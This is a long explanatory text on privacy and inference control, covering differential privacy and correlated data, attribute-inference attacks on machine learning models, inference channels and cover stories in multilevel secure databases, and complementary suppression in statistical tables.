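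Dwork and Naor concede that this informant is "arguably contrived". Their theorem shows that no useful release is safe against every possible reader, but it does not show how often real readers have the knowledge they would need. A data holder could promise protection only against plausible readers, but would then have to decide what those readers know. The argument still seems to refute the absolute promise. A similar promise is possible with encryption because the recipient has a key that the eavesdropper lacks, whereas the honest user and the attacker of a public database receive the same answers and may be the same person.

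### A study of smoking and cancer

When a release contains a scientific finding, disclosure doesn't require an informant. Suppose a study follows 5,000 smokers and 5,000 non-smokers at a time when nobody knows that smoking causes lung cancer. By the end, 750 of the smokers and 50 of the non-smokers have developed lung cancer. (The numbers are invented.) Ms Y smokes openly. Before the study, her insurer would have put her risk at 8%, the average for everybody. Now the insurer puts it at 15% and raises her premium.

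The insurer has therefore learned something about Ms Y that it could not have learned without the study's data, and this has harmed her financially. By Dalenius's standard this is a disclosure, whether or not she took part. If she was one of the 750 smokers with cancer, leaving her out would have changed the smokers' rate only from 15% (750 in 5,000) to 14.98% (749 in 4,999), and the insurer would still have raised her premium.

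Few people would want to suppress the study to prevent this, and Ms Y may benefit from knowing the risk. Dwork and Frank McSherry therefore replaced the absolute standard with a relative one, which compares what could happen with and without a person's record in the data. Differential privacy, whose formula appears in the discussion of reconstruction, limits the difference between the two. Dwork and Naor explain that a harmful disclosure may still happen, but the participant's record will not cause it, and she could not have avoided it by staying out of the data or lying.

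This gives people a good reason to take part in a study. It gives them less reason to welcome the results.

### Relatives in the data

The comparison in differential privacy changes one record and holds the others fixed. Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala objected in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* (2011) that a person's participation can leave traces in other people's records. *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property* (2017) recounts that they disputed the popular claim that differential privacy makes no assumptions about how the data arose. In a 2012 paper, they argued that it assumes records are independent, and wrote that "assumptionless privacy definitions are a myth".

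Families are harder to protect than individuals. Suppose ten relatives take part in a hospital study, and either all ten carry a certain gene variant or none does. A reader thinks both are equally likely and knows that 20 other participants carry it, so the true count is either 20 or 30. The hospital adds the same noise as in the schizophrenia example before publishing the count. One person's record can then change the probability of any result by a factor of at most 2, but ten records can change it by a factor of up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Two times out of three, the published count will make the reader 99.9% sure whether the ten relatives carry the variant.

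Suppose Mr X, one of the ten, had refused to take part. The other nine would still have changed the count by nine, and the reader would usually have become 99.8% sure about him. The guarantee would still have held, because including his record would have made almost no difference. But it would not have protected him from what his relatives' records revealed, and he had no say in their decisions to take part.

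The definition of differential privacy doesn't assume that records are independent, but the stronger claim that readers can't learn much about anyone in the data does require that assumption. *Evaluating Differential Privacy on Correlated Datasets Using Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (2025) treats differential privacy as a property of the publishing procedure alone, which holds however strongly the records correlate, and then gives an example in which such a procedure leaks a great deal about individual entries.

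The value of ε is also a poor guide to how much a reader can learn. *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms* (2016) found that when people's values tend to rise and fall together, small changes in the strength of that correlation sometimes have enormous effects on what a reader can infer about individuals. Adding noise to a total, the most familiar method, can be among the worst choices for such data.

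A data holder can protect a family by limiting the combined influence of its ten records to what one record had before. This requires about ten times as much noise, which would largely hide the family's contribution of ten. But it is hard to say where a family ends, since cousins share genes, and so to a lesser degree do strangers with common ancestors. The smokers' records in the smoking study are also correlated, because tobacco affects most people's lungs in similar ways. Hiding that correlation would hide the study's result, so a data holder has to decide which correlations are findings and which reveal private facts about a family. Kifer and Machanavajjhala are right that a data holder can't use a formula to decide this without making assumptions about the world.

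### Attacks and educated guesses

The same difficulty arises in experiments on machine learning models. In 2014, Matthew Fredrikson and colleagues studied models that recommend doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, based on a patient's genes and background. They found that someone with access to such a model and some demographic information about a patient could predict the patient's genetic markers. Differential privacy prevented this if ε was small enough, but in simulated clinical trials the doses recommended by those private models increased the risk of strokes, bleeding and death.

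A later attack by Fredrikson and colleagues shows how this kind of inference works. The attacker knows everything about a person except one attribute, including the outcome the model tries to predict. They enter each possible value of the missing attribute and see what the model predicts. For each value, they then multiply how common it is by how often the model makes that prediction for people with the known outcome.

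Suppose, again with invented figures, that 40% of patients have variant A and 60% have variant B, and a certain patient takes a low dose. The model recommends a low dose if the attacker enters A and a high dose if they enter B. For patients who need a low dose, it recommends a low dose 80% of the time and a high dose 20% of the time. The scores are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 for A and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 for B, so the attacker guesses A. The calculation does not require the patient's record to have been in the training data. A model that recommends the right doses has to reflect the effect of the genes, and the attack uses that relationship to infer the patient's variant from their dose.

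To find out whether such attacks reveal anything more, Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, compared them with imputation, the standard statistical practice of filling in missing values from similar records. They used 925,128 records from Texas hospitals and about 1.7 million from US census data, and trained a small neural network on 50,000 records from each collection. The hospital network predicted a patient's surgical procedure, and the census network predicted whether a person earned more than $90,000. The imputation method never used these networks. The table gives the accuracy of imputation and of the best attack that only queried the networks.

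| Unknown attribute | Always guess the most common value | Imputation | Best query attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, census data | 52% | 59% | 64% |
| Race, census data | 78% | 82% | 83% |
| Gender, hospital data | 62% | 66% | 68% |
| Ethnicity, hospital data | 72% | 72% | 74% |

Jayaraman and Evans conclude that the attack succeeds mainly because of imputation, which is one of its steps. Three other attacks mostly did no better than always guessing the most common value. The best attack gained five points on gender in the census data, but according to the paper's formulas, it also used each person's true income bracket, which the imputation formula leaves out. Since income differs between men and women, some of those five points may have come from the income bracket and not from the network.

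Average accuracy can hide the cases that matter most, as the census experiment showed for minority residents. Jayaraman and Evans therefore ran a second test, in which the attacker had to pick the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic from 10,000 in the training data. Random picks would be right about 28% of the time, because that was the share of patients who were Hispanic. The researchers also varied how many similar records the attacker already had.

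| Records the attacker has | Imputation | Attack using queries | Attack inspecting the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

The last column is for an attacker who can examine the network's internal units. The attacker takes records whose ethnicity they know and relabels all the non-Hispanic ones as Hispanic. They then find the ten units that respond more strongly to patients who are Hispanic than to the relabeled ones, and use those units to rank the candidates.

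With 5,000 similar records, the three methods are about equally good, given the variation between runs. With only 50, imputation does no better than picking at random, while inspecting the network succeeds 50% of the time, because the network substitutes for population data that the attacker lacks. Jayaraman and Evans found that the risk was about the same for people whose records were not in the training data, and that neither differentially private training nor removing the most vulnerable records reduced it. Fredrikson and colleagues' success in reducing the risk with a very small ε doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the worse doses suggest that the noise had damaged the relationship between genes and dose that made the model medically useful.

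Recent work on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones) faces a similar measurement problem. *RAPID* (2026) divides existing tests into those that check whether a synthetic record matches a real person's identifying details and sensitive value, and those that train a model on the synthetic records and measure how well it predicts the real ones. It warns that tests based on matches can be misleading when one value is much more common than the others. In the table of virus tests, for instance, a synthetic file that marked everybody negative would be right about 99% of people and reveal nothing about any of them. Tests based on predictions also need a comparison, preferably with people whose records were not used to make the synthetic data.

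### What the data leak and what the world makes predictable

Comparing three estimates of a person's secret shows how much a reader learns from a study's general findings and how much from that person's own record. The reader makes the first estimate from outside knowledge only, the second from a release that omits the person's record, and the third from the release as published. For Ms Y, the estimates are 8%, 14.98% and 15%. Almost all the change comes from what the study found about smokers in general, and only 0.02 percentage points come from her own record.

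The Asian resident with nine White neighbours in the census example is the opposite case. A reader would guess "White" if the tables left out that resident's record, but would correctly guess "Asian" when it is included. The change comes from the resident's own record, so this is a leak.

*Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off* (2026) points out that the risk of inference comes from the statistical relationship, not from the particular data used to estimate it. If the smoking study had recruited 10,000 other people, the insurer would have reached much the same conclusion about Ms Y. Deleting her record, adding noise or leaving her out of the study can therefore prevent a leak of her data but not the prediction. To prevent that, someone would have to suppress the finding, hide the fact that she smokes, or forbid insurers to act on it.

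Jayaraman and Evans say that many researchers regard such predictions as science and not as a privacy risk. They disagree, citing the computer scientist Graham Cormode, who held that a model poses a privacy risk if it allows a more accurate guess about someone's personal information, even if that person's data had no part in it. Their experiment partly supports him, because someone with only 50 records may be unable to find a relationship that is predictable in principle until a hospital releases a model that contains it. A language model that infers a stranger's traits from their writing can likewise let people make predictions they could not have made on their own.

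The person may also suffer the same harm in both cases, even if the inference is wrong. Li and colleagues note that someone who wrongly believes a person has a sensitive condition may still treat them as if they had it. But the data holder's responsibility differs between the two cases. A hospital can reasonably promise a patient that her record will not expose her, and can test this by comparing results with and without the record. It can't promise that nobody will work out her diagnosis from her age, habits and brother's medical history.

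## Inference channels in multilevel secure databases

Armed forces use multilevel secure databases to protect their secrets. They can't rely on releasing only statistics about groups, because a payroll clerk or a ground crew needs exact facts about a particular person or aircraft.

The usual security levels, from lowest to highest, are unclassified, confidential, secret and top secret. Users can't read entries above their own clearance. Another rule stops programs that run with a high clearance from writing to lower entries, where they might leave copies of secrets. Many systems also divide secrets into compartments, which users need separate permission to read.

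In a paper in Burns's workshop collection *Research Directions in Database Security IV* (1993), Sushil Jajodia points out that even a database with the highest US government security rating does not prevent inference. Ashby, Jajodia and colleagues, in *Inference and Aggregation Issues In Secure Database Management Systems*, add that such a database is no better at preventing it than one rated three grades lower. The weakness comes from what the data mean, but the ratings only measure how reliably the software enforces its rules.

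### From rank to salary

The payroll system with secret salaries and open ranks can be worked through with two unclassified tables, one of staff and one of pay.

| Employee | Rank |
|---|---|
| Ames | Clerk |
| Boyd | Analyst |
| Cole | Analyst |
| Dunn | Director |

| Rank | Pay (thousands) |
|---|---|
| Clerk | 30 |
| Analyst | 45 |
| Director | 90 |

Cole is an analyst and analysts earn 45, so Cole earns 45.

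The inference works because rank determines pay. Database designers call this a functional dependency. A column X determines a column Y, written X → Y, if no two rows have the same value of X but different values of Y. Here employee → rank and rank → pay, so employee → pay. Dependencies need not hold in reverse. For example, rank does not determine employee, since there are two analysts.

Making the pay table secret would not fully solve the problem. Boyd knows his own salary, and if he also knows that rank determines pay, he can work out Cole's. That rule about the data may not be stored as an entry anywhere. Chen reports that most channels in multilevel databases arise from combining data with constraints or other information about the data. In Jajodia's example, an unclassified value A and a secret value B must add up to less than 20. Users who know the constraint and see that A is 15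 can infer that B is below 5.

A query can also leak a secret through its conditions. In another of Jajodia's examples, an unclassified table lists each employee's project, and a secret table lists each project's type. An unclassified user asks for the names of employees whose projects appear in the secret table. The answer contains only unclassified names, but it shows which projects have secret entries. The system can easily prevent this leak by ignoring data above the user's clearance when answering the query. The payroll inference is harder to stop because the user may read each table.

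### Deductive, abductive and probabilistic channels

Thomas Garvey, Teresa Lunt and Mark Stickel of SRI International classified inference channels by how much the reader has to add to the open data. In a deductive channel, the reader can prove the secret from the open data alone, as with the two payroll tables. In an abductive channel, the reader could complete the proof by adding a plausible assumption or a fact from elsewhere. In a probabilistic channel, the reader can infer the secret with more confidence than the data holder will accept.

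In their example of an abductive channel, one open table lists employees' names and addresses, another lists salaries under code numbers, and only a secret table shows which code belongs to which employee. A designer then adds each person's start date to the salary table. Start dates aren't sensitive, but colleagues often know them. Someone who remembers when Cole joined can look up that date, and if only one salary is listed with it, that salary is Cole's. If many people with different salaries started on the same day, they learn much less.

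Garvey and colleagues proposed finding such gaps with a program that tries to prove the secret from the open data. If the open data isn't enough, the program lists the assumptions that would complete the proof. Each assumption and each step has a weight, and a low total indicates a dangerous channel. If an assumption has a weight of 10 and a step has a weight of 1, a proof with one assumption and three steps totals 13, while a proof with three assumptions and one step totals 31. The security manager then judges whether users are likely to know the assumed facts. In the salary example, the program would report that the proof needs Cole's start date, and the manager would have to recognise that half the office knows it.

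The destination of a military flight illustrates a probabilistic channel. The destination may be secret while the aircraft's range, its load and its departure airfield are open. Suppose there are 16 equally likely destinations, and the open facts rule out all but four. Dorothy Denning and Matthew Morgenstern proposed measuring this kind of narrowing by the share of the reader's uncertainty that it removes:

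(H(y) − H(y given x)) / H(y)

H is the uncertainty about the secret y, measured in bits. The open facts x narrow 16 equally likely destinations to four, which lowers H from four bits to two and so removes (4 − 2) / 4, or half, of the uncertainty. The result ranges from 0, when x reveals nothing about y, to 1, when x reveals y completely.

Ashby and colleagues report that the measure's inventors saw two serious drawbacks: the uncertainties are very hard to estimate, and it doesn't account for the work an inference requires. For example, an encrypted message usually scores 1, because a reader could in principle try every key.

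Garvey and colleagues wanted to avoid inventing probabilities that nobody knew. Ordinary probability requires a figure for each of the four remaining airfields, such as 25%. They preferred a method that assigns belief to the four as a group, so the probability for any one of them could be anywhere from 0 to 100%. This represents the reader's knowledge more accurately, but it doesn't help a security manager decide whether the probability for the true destination exceeds a limit such as 30%.

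Some inference channels reveal too little to be worth closing. Jajodia imagines a table showing how much fuel a plane needs for each destination. Anyone who knows how much fuel a particular plane is taking on could use the table to narrow down its destination. But if many destinations need the same amount, the data holder may accept the risk rather than give everyone who fuels planes a secret clearance.

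### Facts that are sensitive only together

In the payroll example, open facts imply a secret one. Aggregation is a related problem in which the data holder considers a collection more sensitive than any item in it. The standard example is an intelligence agency's telephone directory, in which each entry is unclassified but the whole book is classified.

Rules about collections often depend on their size. Victoria Ashby examined guides that tell US military staff how to classify information, and found that some army systems treated more than five records as secret and smaller numbers as unclassified. A user could get round such a rule by asking for five records, writing them down and asking for five more. The rule also leaves unclear what the sixth record reveals. Ashby and colleagues suggest that the agency with the telephone directory might be trying to protect the number of staff, the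 strength of each department or the identities of special employees, each of which would need a different rule.

For other collections, the secret is easier to identify. A report that one circuit in a communications network is down is harmless, but from a list of all the failed circuits, an enemy may infer where one more failure would cut the network in two. The data holder could try to protect the few reports that expose this weakness. A limit on the number of records seems to be a stopgap for data holders who haven't yet identified the secret, and some researchers considered such limits fundamentally unsound.

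In another form of aggregation, a list of names and a list of salaries may both be open while who earns what is secret. Designers can handle this fairly well by storing the lists separately and making the table that connects them secret, as in the start-date example. But Lunt warned that this fails if both lists are in the same order, because a reader can match the third name with the third salary.

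Jajodia treated aggregation as a kind of inference problem. The later report by Ashby and colleagues describes inference as a vulnerability and aggregation as a type of rule, often adopted to reduce that vulnerability. The later distinction is more useful because it shows that a rule may fail to protect the secret it was written to protect.

### Searching for channels

Designers can find the payroll channel by checking the database's schema, which describes its tables, columns and rules. Su and Gultekin Ozsoyoglu studied how to assign security levels that are consistent with functional dependencies. If X determines Y and users know this, X should have at least as high a level as Y. An unclassified rank and a secret salary break this rule, because rank determines pay. Raising the level of rank would close the channel, but it would also hide ranks from users without clearance who need to know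 them. The method covers only the dependencies that someone has recorded, so it would miss the start-date channel unless the designer realised that a start date can almost identify a person.

Thomas Hinke drew the database as a network, with entities as points and relationships as links, and looked for chains of open links that connect the same two points as a secret link. Such a chain may reveal the secret relationship. Suppose a company keeps secret which client sponsors each project, but openly lists which office runs each project and which clients each office serves. If each office serves only one client, a reader can go from project to office to client.

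*Detection and elimination of inference channels in multilevel relational database systems* (Qian, Stickel and colleagues, 1993) describes DISSECT, a tool that automates this search. DISSECT follows foreign keys, which are columns that identify rows in other tables. With help from the designer, it can also find columns that users could match because they hold the same kind of value, even though the schema doesn't link them.

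A second path indicates only a possible inference channel. For example, the company's projects and clients may also be connected through the cities where they are based, but a client in the same city as a project isn't necessarily its sponsor. DISSECT lets a person decide whether two paths mean nearly the same thing. The search can also miss channels. Hinke's original method found simple chains but not more complex inferences, and Ashby and colleagues say that Merlin, a later tool based on dependencies, also missed some inferences.

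Schema checks also overlook regularities in the stored data. UC Davis' *Inference Detection in Database Systems* describes a firm where vice-presidents earn different amounts, but employees who share a lower-ranking job title earn the same. A schema tool would find no dependency between title and salary, yet a user who learned one junior employee's salary could infer those of everyone with the same title. The researchers therefore examined users' queries together with the rows they returned. Because detecting every inference is computationally very hard in general, they aimed to make attackers ask more questions, which another program might flag as unusual.

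Stored data can also show that a simple rule is false. If two vice-presidents earn 150 and 180, nobody can infer salary from title alone. Donald Marks generalised this, arguing that if the stored data contain no rule leading from some open facts to a secret, no chain of reasoning connects them, even one that uses outside knowledge. This guarantee is strong but hard to use when names are open. Each name belongs to one person with one salary, so the table always contains a rule from name to salary, and the test can't rule out a channel. For example, a reader who knows that the newer vice-president earns less can still tell which of them earns 150.

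Other systems check for inferences when a user submits a query. At MITRE, a US research organisation, Bhavani Thuraisingham and colleagues added a controller to a commercial database. It checks each query against security rules, the rows it has already released and any outside knowledge its operators have entered. It can then change the query or remove part of the answer. In the payroll example, such a system could show a user either people's ranks or the pay table, but not both. This makes more data available than keeping one of the tables secret from everybody. Chen notes that checking the data at query time takes a lot of computation.

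A controller of this kind has some of the weaknesses of an auditor. Two users can each ask for one table and share the results, and a refusal can reveal information. The controller also depends on its rules being right. In her summary of the workshop in Burns's collection, Lunt pointed out that somebody would have to verify that the rules matched real-world policy, which is itself a hard problem.

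### Outside knowledge and undecidability

Most of these methods rely on what Denning called the closed-world assumption, that the database contains both the secret and everything used to infer it. This makes the search manageable, but it excludes specialist knowledge, common knowledge and common sense. Ashby found classification guides in which individual cargo movements were unclassified but the plan that determined them was classified. An experienced logistics officer who saw enough of the movements could probably reconstruct much of the plan, using knowledge that no one would think to put in the database.

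Garvey and colleagues' approach handles outside knowledge better than the others because the program works out what users would have to know to infer a secret, so it doesn't need a list of what they do know. But it can use only the rules it has, so it won't identify the start date unless one of its rules connects start dates to people. Once the program identifies a fact, the security manager must guess whether anyone knows it. This is easy for a start date, but may be impossible for what a foreign intelligence service has learned from years of observations.

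Another limit would remain even if the data holder knew everything users knew. In *Dr. Bhavani Thuraisingham*, an account of her career, Thuraisingham says that she proved the inference problem unsolvable. The general problem is undecidable, so no procedure can take any database and any set of rules and always finish with a correct answer about whether a channel exists.

Whether this limit applies depends on the kind of rules. If the rules concern a fixed list of statements, a program can check every combination of true and false, which means about a million combinations for 20 statements and about 10³⁰ for 100. The check may be impractical, but it is certain to end. The limit can apply when the rules are about "every" or "some" member of an unlimited collection. Suppose one rule is that every officer reports to another officer. A program that explores its consequences may introduce a second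 officer, then a third, and so on, without reaching the secret or showing that it never will. A person may see that this search is pointless, but no method can recognise every pointless search.

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer noted that, for most inference systems of interest, a systematic search will eventually find a deductive channel if one exists. If none exists, the search may run forever, and the data holder can't tell whether it is about to find one. This makes it easier to prove that a database is unsafe than to prove that it is safe. A tool could still approve some databases by using a cautious test that treats every doubtful case as a channel.

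Undecidability hardly matters for a payroll database with a few tables and simple rules, because a program can check everything in a reasonable time. Outside knowledge is the more serious limit in practice, because it affects even the smallest database and faster computers don't help.

### Records that users can't see

A multilevel database can reveal a secret when it refuses new data. Suppose it allows only one record per flight number and holds a secret record for flight 217. A clerk without a clearance, who can't see that record, tries to enter an unclassified flight 217. If the database rejects the entry as a duplicate, the clerk learns that a hidden flight 217 exists. Overwriting the old record with the new one would avoid this but destroy the secret data. The designers of SeaView, a multilevel database prototype built at SRI, considered overwriting and decided against it.

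Polyinstantiation avoids both problems by keeping both records. The system treats the security level as part of the identifier, so "217, unclassified" and "217, secret" are different entries.

| Flight | Level | Cargo | Destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 217 | Unclassified | Food | Elm |
| 217 | Secret | Weapons | Birch |

The clerk sees only the first row. Users with a secret clearance may see both rows and need to know which to believe. A system for the US Air Force's Military Airlift Command assumed that the secret version was more accurate and showed highly cleared users only that one. This works when the open version is deliberately false. But if the clerk had entered a real correction, highly cleared users would not see it.

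The system can safely refuse an entry when the user has a secret clearance and the existing record is unclassified, since the user can already see that record. In the reverse case, polyinstantiation can fail because some systems let users create records at a level they can't read. If the clerk tries to create a secret flight 217 when one already exists, the system can't keep both records because they would have the same number and level. Bill Maimone, of the database company Oracle, pointed out that the system can't tell the clerk about the conflict either.

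Users can also infer a secret value when a record disappears from the data they can see. Lunt (1990), in *Research Directions in Database Security, II*, describes a rule that makes salaries above $75,000 secret. When everyone gets a 10% rise, people who earned between about $68,200 and $75,000 disappear from the open table. A colleague who saw that someone earned $70,000 before the rise can work out that that person now earns $77,000. The workshop's participants generally agreed that classifying data by value in this way was unsound.

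A classification rule may itself be sensitive. If all flights to Baghdad are top secret, an unclassified user who tries to enter flights to several cities will find that the system rejects or hides only those to Baghdad. The user can then infer that flights to Baghdad are sensitive without having seen a top-secret record.

### Checking a cover story

The data holder can fill a suspicious gap with a cover story. *Inference and Cover Stories*, a declassified paper from the US National Security Agency, gives the example of a plane that carries weapons but has a cover story that it carries food. Leaving the cargo blank might attract attention that would endanger the mission. A cover story can also be vague but true. For example, the weapons could be listed as "supplies".

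A false entry has to agree with everything else a reader can see. Suppose the salary table still shows $70,000 for someone who now earns $77,000. No record is missing, but a colleague who knows that everyone got a rise will notice that this figure hasn't changed.

Flight 217 allows a fuller test. Suppose there are four possible destinations, and these facts about them are open.

| Destination | Fuel needed (tonnes) | Can handle heavy cargo planes |
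|---|---|---|
| Alder | 30 | Yes |
| Birch | 50 | Yes |
| Cedar | 50 | No |
| Elm | 50 | Yes |

The plane is a heavy transport bound for Birch, and the ground crew, who have no clearance, can see it taking on 50 tonnes of fuel. If the cover story is that the plane is going to Alder, a reader will wonder why it needs the extra 20 tonnes. The extra fuel could be for the return flight, but if the reader knows that planes take only the fuel they need to reach their destination, they can conclude that the entry is false. Cedar wouldn't work either, because it can't handle the plane. Elm fits the fuel load and can handle the plane, so it can work as the cover destination.

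If Elm's runway closes for repairs and the closure is public, Birch is the only destination that fits the open facts. A cover story works only if at least one false value fits the open facts. When those facts determine the secret, as in a deductive channel, a false entry can't hide it unless the data holder also falsifies some of the supporting facts. In the payroll example, a false salary of 30 for Cole would conflict with her rank and the pay table. The data holder could also falsify her rank, but colleagues who know what she does could recognize that it was false.

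Some supporting facts have to stay true because people act on them. For example, the ground crew can't put 30 tonnes of fuel in a plane that needs 50. Jajodia left the fuel figures unclassified so that the people who fuel planes wouldn't all need security clearances, but this also limits which cover stories the data holder can use.

Readers can also learn from how the data holder chooses its lies. Suppose the open table lists 50 flights as carrying food, but only 10 do and the other 40 carry weapons. A reader who discovers this pattern knows that a flight listed as carrying food has an 80% chance of carrying weapons. A wider variety of false cargoes would help, provided each one fits the plane's weight, route and handling.

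Garvey and colleagues suggested that abductive reasoning could help create misleading but harmless explanations, and hoped that tools would eventually generate cover stories automatically. Such a tool could check a story against the stored facts, but not against what people see. The story that flight 217 is going to Elm also has to remain believable after the plane lands. If Elm's arrivals log is open, it will also need a false entry, and the staff at Elm will still know that the plane never arrived.

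## Choosing what else to withhold

A data holder who won't publish falsehoods has to protect a secret by withholding some of the facts that support it. There are usually several ways to do this, and some cost honest users far more than others. Suppose a firm wants to keep Cole's salary secret and knows of three ways to work it out:

- from her rank and the pay scale
- from her rank and a union agreement that sets pay by rank
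- from her start date and a list of salaries by start date

Each method needs both of its facts, so withholding either one blocks it. Suppose the firm also scores how much users would miss each item: 4 for ranks, 3 for the pay scale, 3 for the union agreement, 1 for start dates and 5 for the salary list. If it blocks each method separately by withholding the lower-scoring fact, it withholds the pay scale, the agreement and the start dates, for a total score of 7. Withholding ranks and start dates also blocks every method, but the total is only 5 because two of the methods rely on rank.

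The general problem is to find the least valuable set of additional items to withhold so that no one can derive the secret from what remains. Statistical offices have worked on this problem since the 1970s. Designers of multilevel databases encountered it later, and researchers have recently taken it up again in work on access control and deletion.

### A table with one small count

Readers can use a statistical office's published totals to derive counts it has withheld. Suppose this table counts patients with three diseases in three districts, and the office withholds any count below 10 because people in a small group may be easy to identify.

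| District | Disease X | Disease Y | Disease Z | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| B | 30 | 40 | 10 | 80 |
| C | 10 | 15 | 45 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 60 | 80 | 200 |

If the office withholds only the 5, readers can recover it from its row, since 50 − 20 − 25 = 5. If the office also withholds the 20, readers can recover that from its column, since 60 − 30 − 10 = 20, and then find the 5 as before. Any row or column with one withheld count needs at least one more, so the office has to withhold at least four counts, such as the 5, 20, 30 and 40. Statisticians call the three harmless counts complementary suppressions.

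To see how well they protect the 5, call it x. The two withheld counts in district A add up to 25, so disease X has 25 − x patients there. The first column then gives 25 + x patients with disease X in district B, and that district's row gives 45 − x with disease Y. No count can be negative, so x is between 0 and 25.

Larger tables have too many unknowns for this, so offices find the range by linear programming, as Lipton and Wong did for Dalton's salary. The withheld counts are the unknowns, and the published totals are the constraints. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that for two-dimensional tables this is a network-flow problem, a type that computers solve quickly. The example shows why, since a reader who adds 1 to the 5 can keep every total unchanged by subtracting 1 from the 20, adding 1 to the 30 and subtracting 1 from the 40.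 The reader can repeat this until the 20 reaches zero and the 5 has become 25.

### The cheapest pattern

Three other sets of three counts would also protect the 5.

| Other counts withheld | Patients in those counts | Possible range for the 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 20, 10 and 15 | 45 | 0 to 20 |
| 25, 10 and 40 | 75 | 0 to 30 |
| 25, 45 and 15 | 85 | 0 to 20 |
| 20, 30 and 40 | 90 | 0 to 25 |

If the office wants the extra counts to include as few patients as possible, the set in the first row is best. If it also wants the range to reach at least 25, it should withhold the 25, 10 and 40. Of the four sets, the one in the worked example includes the most patients in its extra counts.

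All these ranges hold only if the reader knows none of the withheld counts. In each pattern, a reader who knows one of them can work out the other three. A clinic that treats everyone with disease X in district A knows the 20, and can subtract it from 25 to get the 5. To protect the 5 from a reader who knows any one of the other counts, the office would have to withhold at least six counts. Of the sets that would work, the one with the fewest patients covers 120 and leaves only the 30 and the 45 in the body of the table.

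*Total Protection of Analytic Invariant Information in Cross Tabulated Tables* cites a series of early papers on choosing complementary suppressions, which the statistician Lawrence Cox published between 1975 and 1980. Later researchers restated the problem in terms of networks. Each row and each column is a point, and each withheld count is a line joining its row to its column. If every count is above zero, readers can calculate a withheld count exactly only if its line is not part of a loop. The 5, 20, 30 and 40 form a loop of four lines. Protecting a single secret from exact disclosure therefore means withholding every count on a loop that includes it, and a route-finding program can quickly find the loop that loses the least information.

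The problem becomes hard when a table has several secrets, or when each secret needs a range of a certain width. Loops can share lines, so the best way to protect one secret depends on what the office withholds for the others. A table with ten rows and ten columns has 99 cells besides any one secret, so there are 2⁹⁹, or about 6 × 10²⁹, possible patterns. Early work established that finding the pattern that withholds the least is strongly NP-hard, so no known method is always fast, even if the numbers in the table are small. *Data Security Equals Graph Connectivity* proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether withholding at most p further cells can protect a table, although one variant of the problem takes only linear time.

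An office can avoid gaps with controlled tabular adjustment, which replaces sensitive values with nearby ones and preserves the totals. Here the office could replace the 20, 5, 30 and 40 with 15, 10, 35 and 35, but those four new numbers would be false.

### Raising the level of supporting data

In a multilevel database, the data holder can withhold a supporting fact from some users by raising its security level. Stickel (1994), in *Elimination of inference channels by optimal upgrading*, looked for the set of upgrades with the lowest total penalty. For Cole's salary, each derivation becomes a requirement: upgrade ranks or the pay scale, upgrade ranks or the union agreement, and upgrade start dates or the salary list. Stickel used the Davis-Putnam procedure, a standard method that tests whether a set of such either-or statements can all be true by trying a choice, following its consequences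 and backtracking if they conflict. He extended it to keep searching until it found the solution with the lowest penalty, which here is to upgrade ranks and start dates.

A search like this can take an impractically long time when there are many derivations. In *Maximizing Sharing of Protected Information* (the journal version of a 1999 paper, "Minimal Data Upgrading to Prevent Inference and Association Attacks"), Dawson, De Capitani di Vimercati and colleagues settled for an easier goal. They call a classification minimal if it meets every requirement and lowering any column's level would mean raising another's or breaking a requirement. By this standard, raising the pay scale, the union agreement and the start dates is as good as raising ranks and start dates, even though its total is 7 instead of 5, because lowering any of the three would reopen a derivation.

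The requirements can cover inferences that combine several columns. In a hospital database, for example, a patient's insurer and employer may together reveal the insurance plan. Anyone who can see both must have clearance to see the plan, but neither column alone needs as high a level as the plan. If the plan requires both financial and clinical permission, the hospital can require financial permission for the insurer and clinical permission for the employer. Staff with only one permission can still see one of the two columns.

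When no chain of inferences loops back on itself, the algorithm works backwards from the secrets, giving each supporting column the lowest level that satisfies the requirements on it. If an inference needs several columns, the algorithm sets all but one of them first, then raises the last only as far as necessary. It handles each requirement once, so the running time grows in proportion to the total size of the requirements. When requirements form cycles, it starts with the columns at their highest permitted levels and lowers them step by step for as long as every requirement still holds. This takes quadratic time at worst, so doubling the size of the problem can quadruple the running time.

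These results depend on the security levels forming a lattice, in which any two levels have a single lowest level above both. If the levels can form any partial order, the problem becomes NP-complete. Finding the classification with the lowest total penalty is often NP-hard even for levels in a simple ranking, so the method's speed also depends on its weaker goal.

Dawson and colleagues also let the data holder set a maximum classification level for a column, because some users need the column or already know its contents. If doctors know their patients' illnesses, classifying illness above the doctors' level would create "a false sense of security". But a maximum can make protection impossible. The identity of a patient's doctor reveals roughly what kind of illness the patient has, so the doctor column must have at least as high a level as the illness column. A hospital that makes the doctor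 column public can't keep illnesses secret, and the algorithm detects this conflict before it assigns any final levels.

### Hiding individual values from a user

Many databases now let people control access to single values. *Don't Be a Tattle-Tale* (Pappachan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of Bobby, a university employee who hides his hourly pay. His colleague Carrie's pay, $200, is visible. Both are faculty in California, and the university pays people in the same role and state equally, so a user can tell that Bobby also earns $200. Under another rule, staff in California can't earn more per hour than faculty, so the user also learns an upper limit on the pay of Danny, a staff member who has hidden his.

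Earlier systems allowed a limit like that as long as the exact figure stayed hidden. Pappachan and colleagues instead require full deniability, which means that any value a user would consider possible with every cell hidden must still be possible after they see the data. This is close to Dalenius's ideal, but applies only to inferences that use a specified list of rules.

Each rule lists conditions that can't all be true. In Bobby's case, the conditions are that he and Carrie work in the same state, that they have the same role, and that he earns more. A user who can see that the first two are true can conclude that the third is false, so Bobby earns at most $200. The same rule with the names exchanged shows that he earns at least $200. Hiding Bobby's state stops the user from checking one of the conditions. But postcode determines state, and Danny has the same postcode as Bobby and a visible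 state, so the user can work out Bobby's state. The system must therefore hide one of their postcodes too, and it keeps hiding cells until every hidden cell is safe.

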